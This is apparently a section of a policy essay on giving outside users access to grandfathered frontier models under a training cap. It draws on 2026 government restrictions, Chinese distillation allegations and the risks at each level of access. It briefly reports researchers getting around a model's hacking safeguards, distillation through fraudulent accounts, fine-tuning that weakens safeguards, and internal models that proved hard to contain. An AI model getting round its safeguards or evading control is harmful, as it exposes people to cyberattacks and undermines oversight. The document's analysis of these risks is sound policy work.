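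Barnett's examples of fallen leaders rely heavily on free entry. Apple was free to release a better phone even if it used more computing power than Nokia's. If the law had reserved that power for phones already on sale, Nokia might have lasted much longer. Under a training cap, a newcomer could still overtake a grandfathered model with a better design, but not by using more computing power, which is one of the most reliable routes.

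A cap also changes the case for allowing temporary profits. A leader's high profits would normally attract competitors, but when the leader's model is grandfathered, competitors cannot train one of the same size, so part of the profit comes from the legal ban rather than from invention. A price rule that treated later improvements more generously than the original model, as the Bell decree did with later patents, would preserve much of the reward that concerns Goldstein and Salib.

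## Government limits on access to the strongest models in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. In June the US government stepped in, and for a few weeks only organisations it had approved could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A duty to provide access to capped models would have to address such restrictions, because ordering a company to supply its model achieves little if the government can forbid the sale.

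### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, after AI models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order directs security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

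The order sets no computation threshold, so the category of models it covers would not match one defined by a training cap. It could include a small model with exceptional hacking skills and exclude a much larger model without them.

The order invites developers to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it
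- help the government choose those partners

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that the period was 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

All of this is formally voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing AI models. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company left off the list of partners could not rely on the order to challenge its exclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

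In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Bharath Reddy expects few developers to decline to take part. The test is secret, so a developer has to engage with the government to learn whether its model is covered. Taking part also gives the developer a say in who gets early access, which is a commercial advantage.

The agencies drew up the detailed framework by early August, but the White House did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition.

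### The two June releases

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

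The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, attackers could get most of what the ban withheld by using other models.

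On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the ban. By then Anthropic had agreed to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it released current and future models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

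In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), also dated June 26, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access and that OpenAI did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisations they were.

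The government was again worried about hacking. In OpenAI's tests, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Everyone else waited 13 days for access, until July 9.

Neither release went through the order's framework, which did not exist yet. The government used export controls against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls made the request hard to refuse. That is plausible, but a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release when Anthropic shut off its models. The export controls may therefore better explain why OpenAI kept cooperating than why it started.

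### Glasswing and Daybreak

The companies began restricting access before the government did. In April Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to around 50 businesses and other organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed adding about 70 more. By July Anthropic was working to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

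Anthropic chose the partners itself, mainly companies and agencies that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. In June it promised a broader programme to which cybersecurity organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner", which suggests there had been no regular application process. It also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards.

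The public and restricted versions both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but they differ in what they can be used for. At launch, the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, so most customers lost little. But the safeguards sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A drug-discovery start-up outside the biology programme could therefore buy Fable 5 at the same price as everyone else and be unable to use it for most of its work. An access duty that regulated only prices would not prevent this.

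Anthropic also keeps all requests to these models for 30 days to look for misuse. Even large customers may find this condition hard to accept. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft removed Fable 5 from an internal tool because the 30-day retention conflicted with Microsoft's rule against retention.

OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for a model specialised in cybersecurity. In July CNBC reported that the government had begun to decide who could join both programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the report to two people familiar with the matter and gives the name of the government's scheme as Gold Eagle. A White House official denied the report, telling reporters that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with the export ban in June, though it could be accurate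 about the partner lists.

### Why defenders might go first

Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in hospital software within an hour. If everyone gets the model on the same day, an attacker can exploit the flaw that afternoon, while the software's maker has to write a fix, test it and get thousands of hospitals to install it. Giving defenders the model a few weeks earlier lets them start this work before an attacker can use the model to find the flaw.

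Glasswing's early results support this argument. By late May its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software within a month, InfoQ reports. These flaws stay dangerous until somebody fixes them, but the count indicates how many an attacker with the same model might have found.

A head start works only if attackers cannot get a similar model and the partners keep theirs secure. In the spring Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos. A ban based on nationality can also stop defenders from working, and more than 100 security researchers objected to the June order for that reason. Chatham House adds that shutting out allied countries' AI safety institutes reduces what anyone learns about the risks.

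Under a training cap, a grandfathered model might remain unusually good at hacking for years, so the government would have a reason to restrict it for longer. But defenders would also have more time to use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in existing software. Those fixes would make it less useful to attackers, at least until people write new software. A regulator could therefore review the restriction at fixed intervals and widen access as defenders fix the vulnerabilities.

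### Who was left out, and why

The administration did not disclose how it would vet organisations for Mythos or on what grounds, according to DW. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that in September companies were eager to become trusted partners but could not find out how. That month, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know.

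Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress gives two examples of possible abuse. A president could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank opposes this administration and offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect such abuse without a published list or criteria. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes a similar criticism of the June export letter, calling it "standardless" and based on disputed technical facts. The letter came while Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

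Secrecy can also favour large developers, because a company that knows what the government will test can prepare for it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. However, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that various smaller companies attended the August briefing alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

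Customers with early access also gain an advantage over their competitors. A software company that gets a model two weeks before its rivals can launch a feature first, but that may not matter much in the long run. A security company that gets Mythos several months early could benefit more, because its customers pay it to find flaws.

The June ban hurt allied governments. Early that month, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the EU lost it within days. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American. By July the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still negotiating for Mythos, according to Axios. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

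European competition law could not easily fix this. If the European Commission ordered Anthropic to supply a European company and the US government forbade it, Anthropic would have to disobey one of them, and would probably argue that the American ban justified its refusal to supply.

The problem would be worse under an international training cap. A country that joined would give up the right to train models as large as the ones American companies already had, and would presumably want guaranteed use of those models in return. The events of June suggest that a company's promise would not be enough, so the treaty would have to bind the American government as well.

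### Chips as a second limit

Even without security restrictions, there may not be enough computing capacity to meet demand for the best models, because every request uses chip time. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that computing capacity, security and US government aims will all restrict access to frontier models, and that each of these limits makes the others worse.

The shortage of computing power affected Anthropic's plans for Fable 5. At launch, the company planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks. Subscribers would then have to pay for use separately until Anthropic had enough capacity. The White House also reportedly objected to expanding Glasswing partly because of limited computing power. One source told the Wall Street Journal that Mythos would use so much that the government might have less for itself.

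Leicht expects governments to join this competition, perhaps by giving American companies priority access to American models. He suggests that other countries offer AI companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for a contractual guarantee of access. If a company broke its promise, the country could cut off the power. This gives an ally some leverage it would not have as an ordinary customer.

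People often reply that running a model gets cheaper every year. Leicht answers that this helps only with last year's model, since each new frontier model needs more computation than the one before. That answer depends on frontier models continuing to grow. Under a training cap, the best permitted model would grow much more slowly or stay the same size, so falling costs would gradually make it available to more people. Companies could also move chips from training to serving customers. The shortage would then be worst in the first years of a cap, unless demand grew faster than costs fell.

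An access duty would not add any chips. If customers wanted 15 trillion tokens a day and the incumbent could supply 10 trillion, the duty could only change which customers got less than they wanted. Cutting every customer's request by a third would be simple, but a hospital might suffer more from the cut than an advertising agency.

### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

An access duty usually compels an unwilling company to sell. In June, Anthropic wanted to supply its customers, but the government stopped it. To guarantee access, a statute capping training would therefore have to place duties on both the incumbent and the agency that vets applicants.

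The agency could start by publishing its criteria, as the Google judgment does for qualified competitors. For a model with strong hacking abilities, an applicant might have to prove its identity, show that it defends particular systems, secure its own computers and accept monitoring. Publishing these criteria would not require the government to reveal its classified test, which concerns the model rather than the customer.

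The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Many of these organisations could not pass a demanding security audit, so the agency could approve a specialist company to use the model on their behalf.

A deadline would stop the agency from refusing applicants by never answering them. Automatic approval after, say, 30 days would be reckless for a dangerous model. It would be safer if, when the agency missed the deadline, the applicant got the version with safeguards at once and its request for the full version went to an appeal body.

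That body would have to see the classified evidence and compare cases. If one security company got access and a similar one did not, the agency would have to explain the difference. Others have called for similar checks. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model. Amodei supports government power to block dangerous releases but has asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

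An appeal would have done little for the customers who waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, because the wait would have ended when the appeal had barely begun. Under a cap, an appeal would be much more useful. If a grandfathered model remains more capable for four years than any model a newcomer may train, a company that wins its appeal after three months would still have access for most of that period.

### Models that never go on sale

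All these procedures depend on the incumbent offering its model to somebody. In late November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved hard to contain or control in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

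These reports are about safety, and no access duty existed that could have influenced the companies. But the reports show that withholding a model is a realistic choice. A company can use the withheld model to write software, improve its other products and do research while its customers get something weaker.

An access duty that applied only to models on sale could make it more attractive for owners to keep their models for internal use. Suppose a grandfathered model would earn its owner $5 billion a year if sold on the owner's own terms and $4 billion if kept for internal work. Without an access duty, the owner would sell. If a duty reduced the profit from selling to $3 billion, the owner would do better to withdraw the model, and access seekers would get nothing. If the regulated price left the owner $4.5 billion, it would still sell. A price that looks generous to the incumbent may therefore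 be necessary if the law lets it withhold the model.

The executive order has a similar gap. Its 30-day review comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so the review has no set date if a developer never plans such a release. The developer may still ask whether its model is covered.

A cap statute could close the gap by basing the duty to provide access on use instead of sale. Once an owner had used a grandfathered model in its business for more than a short testing period, it would have to offer the model to vetted customers too. Requiring this would be dangerous if the model really was too hard to control, so the statute could let the owner stop using the model for anything except safety research instead. This option would also test the owner's sincerity, because a company that considers a model too dangerous for carefully vetted outsiders should have some difficulty justifying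 its own staff's use of the model to build products.

A rule about a company's internal use of its models would be harder to check than a rule about sales, because there would be no outside customers to complain about problems such as slow service. Inspectors would need the company's own records of which models it ran, for how long and for what purpose.

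## Distillation, fine-tuning and the spread of risk

Vetting controls who may use a model, but an approved customer can still distill it, which means training another model on its answers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and in September US security agencies named six Chinese companies. Distillation could also help a law-abiding rival become less dependent on an incumbent. Whoever designs an access duty therefore has to decide whether customers may distill the models they rent.

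### The allegations against six Chinese companies

Anthropic had already accused three of the companies in February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it reported that they had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. Anthropic traced the requests using internet addresses, metadata and information from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, but its account is specific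 about numbers and methods.

In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models, as Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that these four companies, as well as StepFun and Z.AI, had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the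 data.

The agencies mostly made these claims without showing their evidence, and some details are inconsistent. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant the updates, but the dates would still be wrong because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025.

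They also alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the timing makes any effect unlikely. On July 21, when Kimi K3 was already out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation. By then, the June shutdown had limited Fable 5's time on public sale to just over three weeks in total.

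China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry had not answered the specific allegations and that, as far as was publicly known, the companies had not either.

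Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). But the Chinese developers published the weights of those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic had tried to keep the Chinese companies from using its models.

Public documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers distill American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other records for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. The disagreements are about how much of this distillation breaks the rules and how much it helps.

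### How much distillation helps a rival

To distill a stronger model through an API, a developer collects questions or tasks and buys the model's answers to them. It then discards the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest. This is especially useful for a skill the developer's own model lacks, because the answers are examples of good work.

The original form of distillation, published in 2015, trains a new model to match the probability that a stronger model gives to every possible next fragment of text. If the stronger model gives one word 60% and another 30%, both figures are useful for training. An API usually returns only the chosen word, so its customers get less information than this method requires. A company with a weights licence could see all the probabilities and copy the model more thoroughly, and the incumbent would have no requests to monitor.

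In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert tried to estimate the effect of the three campaigns. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference. But if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion.

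Examples are only a starting point, because the best models also need extensive reinforcement learning. Its practice attempts have to come from the rival's own model, so the rival has to pay for the chips that generate them. Lambert therefore thinks distillation is becoming less important. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that training on some models' answers unexpectedly makes the new model worse.

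*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It estimates that distillation might let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin, and the savings vary greatly between tests. Small models also absorb less of the original model's ability. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion weights at a time, scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions. Models trained on its answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion weights and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

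Nobody has measured how much of the narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, which fits the second view better.

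Even a several-fold reduction in the computation needed would matter under a training cap. If distillation cut a newcomer's requirement by a factor of five, that could be enough to match DeepSeek-R1 within the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Matching a model grandfathered at 10^26 FLOP would still take 20 times the limit. If better methods also cut the requirement by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier examples, the newcomer would match that model in about two years and nine months, compared with a little over four years without distillation. The wait would be longer if distillation and the better methods partly saved the same computation.

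### Contract bans and the dilemma for an access duty

OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms restrict training a competing system without its permission. Distillation itself is legal, so providers protect their models mainly through these contracts and the technical measures that enforce them.

Some people think the providers deserve no more than that. Masnick compares distillation to learning from other people's work and points out that the leading companies trained their models on other people's writing. Anthropic paid authors a large settlement over pirated books. This weakens the charge of theft, although a customer who agrees not to distill a model and then does so has still broken a contract, unlike someone who reads a book.

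The bans most restrict the companies that obey them. Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers worried about such clauses in 2022 and 2023, although no provider took action against the smaller ones. Sequoia, a venture capital firm with an investor's interest in the matter, writes in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that a Western developer may lawfully learn from a Chinese open model but not from the answers of GPT or Claude. If the American agencies are right about the source of Chinese progress, law-abiding American developers are getting the abilities of American models through Chinese ones.

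A cap statute could override the bans and let access seekers distill any model they pay to use. This right would weaken an incumbent's position more than any other short of a weights licence, because the rival would end up with a model that nobody could switch off. It would also increase the number of capable models outside the control of the company that built the original safeguards.

A provider protects its model by training it to refuse some requests and by running separate programs that screen requests and answers. A rival that distills the model, by training its own on the answers, does not get those programs. The rival's model picks up the refusals only if they are in its training data, and a rival collecting useful answers has little reason to include them. Anthropic therefore expects distilled models to lack its safeguards. In April the White House official Michael Kratsios made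 a related complaint about political neutrality, according to Axios.

Anthropic published no tests of the safeguards on the distilled models. A new developer can add its own safeguards, and might have to if it is under the same safety laws as the incumbent. The danger is greater when the developer is not subject to those laws or publishes the weights.

If the statute left the bans in place, rivals would remain customers. They could build applications, but the incumbent would still decide what they could learn from its model. Overriding the bans would not make them fully independent either. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for breakthroughs from more advanced companies. Telephone companies that rented lines and never built their own had a similar problem.

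For grandfathered models, the choice would matter mainly under the MIRI draft, because Aguirre's way of counting computation would already rule out most distillation of them.

Defences against distillation can also harm lawful customers. The American agencies advised providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, which a fast-growing start-up might also do. They also advised providers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect malicious distillation. A customer wrongly suspected of this would get a worse product without knowing it, and an incumbent could use the same method to weaken a rival. If providers shared their suspicions, as the agencies also recommended, the customer might lose several suppliers at once. An access duty would need to require providers to give notice of such measures and a reason for them, at least to the regulator.

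### Risk at each level of access

The levels of access differ in what the incumbent can observe and what it can still stop.

| Access | What the incumbent can record | What it can stop later | Main added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| API use | Requests and answers | All further use | Misuse spread across many accounts |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's computers | Training examples, requests and answers | All further use | Training that weakens the safeguards |
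| Permission to distill | The requests that produce training data | Further requests, but not use of the new model | A capable model with weaker safeguards |
| Weights licence | Whatever the licensee reports | Very little, unless special chips enforce the licence | Theft, removal of safeguards and permanent spread |

Anthropic reported in February that API records let it identify the companies and detect MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But 16 million exchanges got through, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replacing those that Anthropic closed.

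A provider can also withdraw a model from every customer at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but no company could withdraw weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

Fine-tuning adds a different risk because further training can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it. If the fine-tuning runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can inspect the training examples, test the adapted model before anyone uses it and keep its separate screening programs running. These checks cost money and may miss something, but the provider can withdraw the adapted model if a problem appears.

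With a weights licence, the licensee could do the same training without those checks. The nearest evidence comes from models whose weights are public. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that these models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails, but lists easier collaboration and adaptation among the benefits.

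Licensing the weights to a few vetted companies is safer than publishing them, but each copy gives thieves another target. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With 20 holders, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Even a single theft matters, because the thief can publish the weights.

### An earlier theory of how capabilities spread

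Capabilities also spread without theft or distillation, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a theory of this process before the current disputes. In their model, better chips turn each dollar into more operations, and better algorithms turn each operation into more performance:

*performance = A(H(investment))*

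Here *H* converts money into operations and *A* converts operations into performance. As both improve, more developers can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In their example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders also get more performance for their money, which is the performance effect, so they stay ahead even as their older capabilities spread to everyone else.

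Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first. That gives governments some time to prepare before others catch up. The leading developers could also use their stronger models defensively, for example to repair software before attackers can use weaker models against it. In biotechnology, however, attackers may have such an advantage that even a better model provides little protection.

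A training cap would change the formula:

*performance = A(the smaller of H(investment) and the limit)*

Cheaper chips would then help followers reach the cap but not help leaders exceed it. Among models trained at the cap, the leaders' advantage would shrink to any better data and methods they kept private. They would have a smaller lead to use for defence, though they could still run more copies of their models. The owner of a grandfathered model would keep a larger advantage.

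Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread. Allowing distillation would shorten that interval, and a leak of licensed weights could end it immediately. Giving vetted defenders API access would make better use of the interval.

### How far behind the open models are

The extra risk from an access duty depends on what people can already download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days earlier a publicly available proprietary model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

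Other measures also put the gap at several months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to five months on a set of narrow tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking gap at six to seven months in October. The tests differ, so these figures do not show that the gap widened again.

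Open models can already do considerable harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker can run such a model privately, so no provider can cut off their access.

An order that gives one more vetted business API access to a model already on public sale therefore adds little risk. A leak of the weights would add more, but attackers would get the capability only months early. If open models trail by three months and the weights leak one month after release, attackers gain about two months. That could still hurt defenders who are halfway through fixing their software.

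This reassurance has limits. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular tests, so an open model may lag further behind on other work than on those tests. Raschka's comparison leaves out unreleased models. An access duty that covered the much stronger internal models described by Axios would carry more risk than one limited to models on public sale.

A training cap would also stop open developers from trying to close the gap in the usual way, by training a larger model. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points, 368 to 337. If a cap set below the computation used to train either model took effect, downloaded copies of Kimi would stay in circulation, but nobody could lawfully train a larger replacement. A gap that now takes three months to close might last for years, and leaked weights would give attackers something they could not soon get elsewhere.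 The extra risk would be smaller for a model trained at the cap, because other developers could lawfully train its equal and might publish the weights.

### The case for wider access

Many people regard exclusive control as the greater danger. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it appeared, but Anthropic did not. The letter, which Masnick quotes at length, argues that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud companies and application builders, and so keep AI's gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". They also let customers adapt a model and keep control of their data, without depending on one supplier.

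Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs these models, so it gains from their spread, but smaller users want control for the same reasons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. A large provider has little commercial reason to offer either service. These examples support small open models more than a right to the strongest ones, although a small company could use a stronger model to help train a small one.

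Independent researchers also need access to the weights, so that they can examine how a model works and repeat a test on exactly the same version. With only an API account, they depend on the provider not to replace the model or close the account after an embarrassing result. Lambert argues in *The Distillation Panic* (2026) that new rules against distillation would mostly hurt Western academics, smaller laboratories and open-model developers, while Chinese companies would continue distilling.

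Defenders benefit from wide access because there are so many of them. A few large companies can protect their own products, but hospitals, local utilities and small software projects need protection too. The Firefox result makes this urgent, because an attacker can use an open model in the days after a fix is published, before most users have installed it. A defender with a stronger model could work out which fixes to install first. If only a few approved organisations have that model, a mistake in the approval process leaves everyone else exposed.

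A company or government with sole control of a much stronger AI system could use it to gain political power through hacking, surveillance or propaganda, while nobody else had the means to detect or resist this. Anthropic gives these dangers as reasons to keep its models' capabilities from authoritarian governments. But the dangers are the same whatever the controller's nationality, and elections and courts offer less protection if officials can keep the system's use secret. A cap that froze one company's lead would increase the dangers by stopping competitors who might otherwise have caught up.

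API access only partly addresses this argument. It spreads the practical benefits and some of the defensive ones, but the incumbent or its government can still end it, as Windsurf and the European Union found. Only weights or permission to distill would give outsiders a capability that nobody could take away. That permanence also makes these forms of access dangerous when something goes wrong. The conflict is greatest for a closed grandfathered model far ahead of anything newcomers are allowed to train, because its owner's exclusive control would last longest and a leak would do the most damage.

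## A worked access duty for a capped model

A law could give outsiders strong rights to use a grandfathered model without giving them a copy that might leak. The hypothetical duty set out here takes that approach. It adapts terms from the older cases, and its numbers are only examples.

Suppose the law limits training to 10^26 FLOP, and one company already owns a model trained with 10^27. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the chips for that training run cost $1.7 billion. Data, staff and experiments bring the total to $3 billion.

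| Term | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who must supply | Any company that has used a grandfathered model in its business for more than 90 days, unless a model that others may lawfully train or download matches it |
| Who may apply | Businesses, researchers and rival developers that pass identity and security checks |
| Levels of access | API use and fine-tuning, with the owner's documentation and tools. Distillation only with the regulator's permission. No weights licence, except for approved cloud companies that host the model |
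| Grounds for refusal | A failed check, documented misuse, non-payment or a government ban, with written reasons within 10 days |
| Price | Cost per token plus a return on capital, with a provisional price from the first day |
| Capacity | 40% of the owner's output for outside customers, with part of that for public services |
| Supervision | An agency with its own inspectors and audited quarterly records |
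| End date | When lawful models from two other developers have matched the version on sale for six months |

At-cap models fall outside the duty. A run at this cap would cost about $170 million in chip rent, which many companies could raise.

Cloud companies already host Claude, and letting them host the grandfathered model would allow it to run on chips that its owner does not have. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

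To check a claim that the data centres are full, inspectors would need to know how the owner uses its chips. Larsen and Dean propose regular disclosures of this, verified by an independent auditor. In their example, 7% of a company's computing power sits idle, which an owner with a waiting list would have to explain. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic publishes a snapshot of its own allocation and plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access its internal risk teams have. Those evaluators would check safety practices, but an access regulator could use many of the same records.

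### Three legal routes

Congress could write the duty into the statute that creates the cap. The duty would then bind every owner of a grandfathered model, and an agency could set prices and hear appeals. An owner would probably sue, arguing that a low regulated price took its property without fair compensation.

Access could instead be a condition of permission to operate the model, like the irrevocable promise that patent owners make to a standards body. An owner that accepted the terms would find it harder to challenge them in court and would risk losing the permission if it broke them. An owner could also refuse the terms and switch the model off, leaving access seekers with nothing. This route still needs a cap statute, because the permission is an exemption from the statute's ban.

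The government could also bargain with the **antitrust waiver** the companies have requested. Congress could require any company that relied on the waiver to supply its rivals, which would directly answer the "moat-digging" complaint and could start before any cap existed. But a company could avoid the duty by declining the waiver, and Altman has already said that safety talks can begin without one. A company may also value permission to hold those talks much less than exclusive control of its best model. Once a statute imposed the cap, the companies would no longer need an agreement among themselves to stop scaling, so the government would lose leverage just as the access problem began. The waiver would also have to exclude talks about access terms, or the incumbents could use it to fix the prices their rivals pay.

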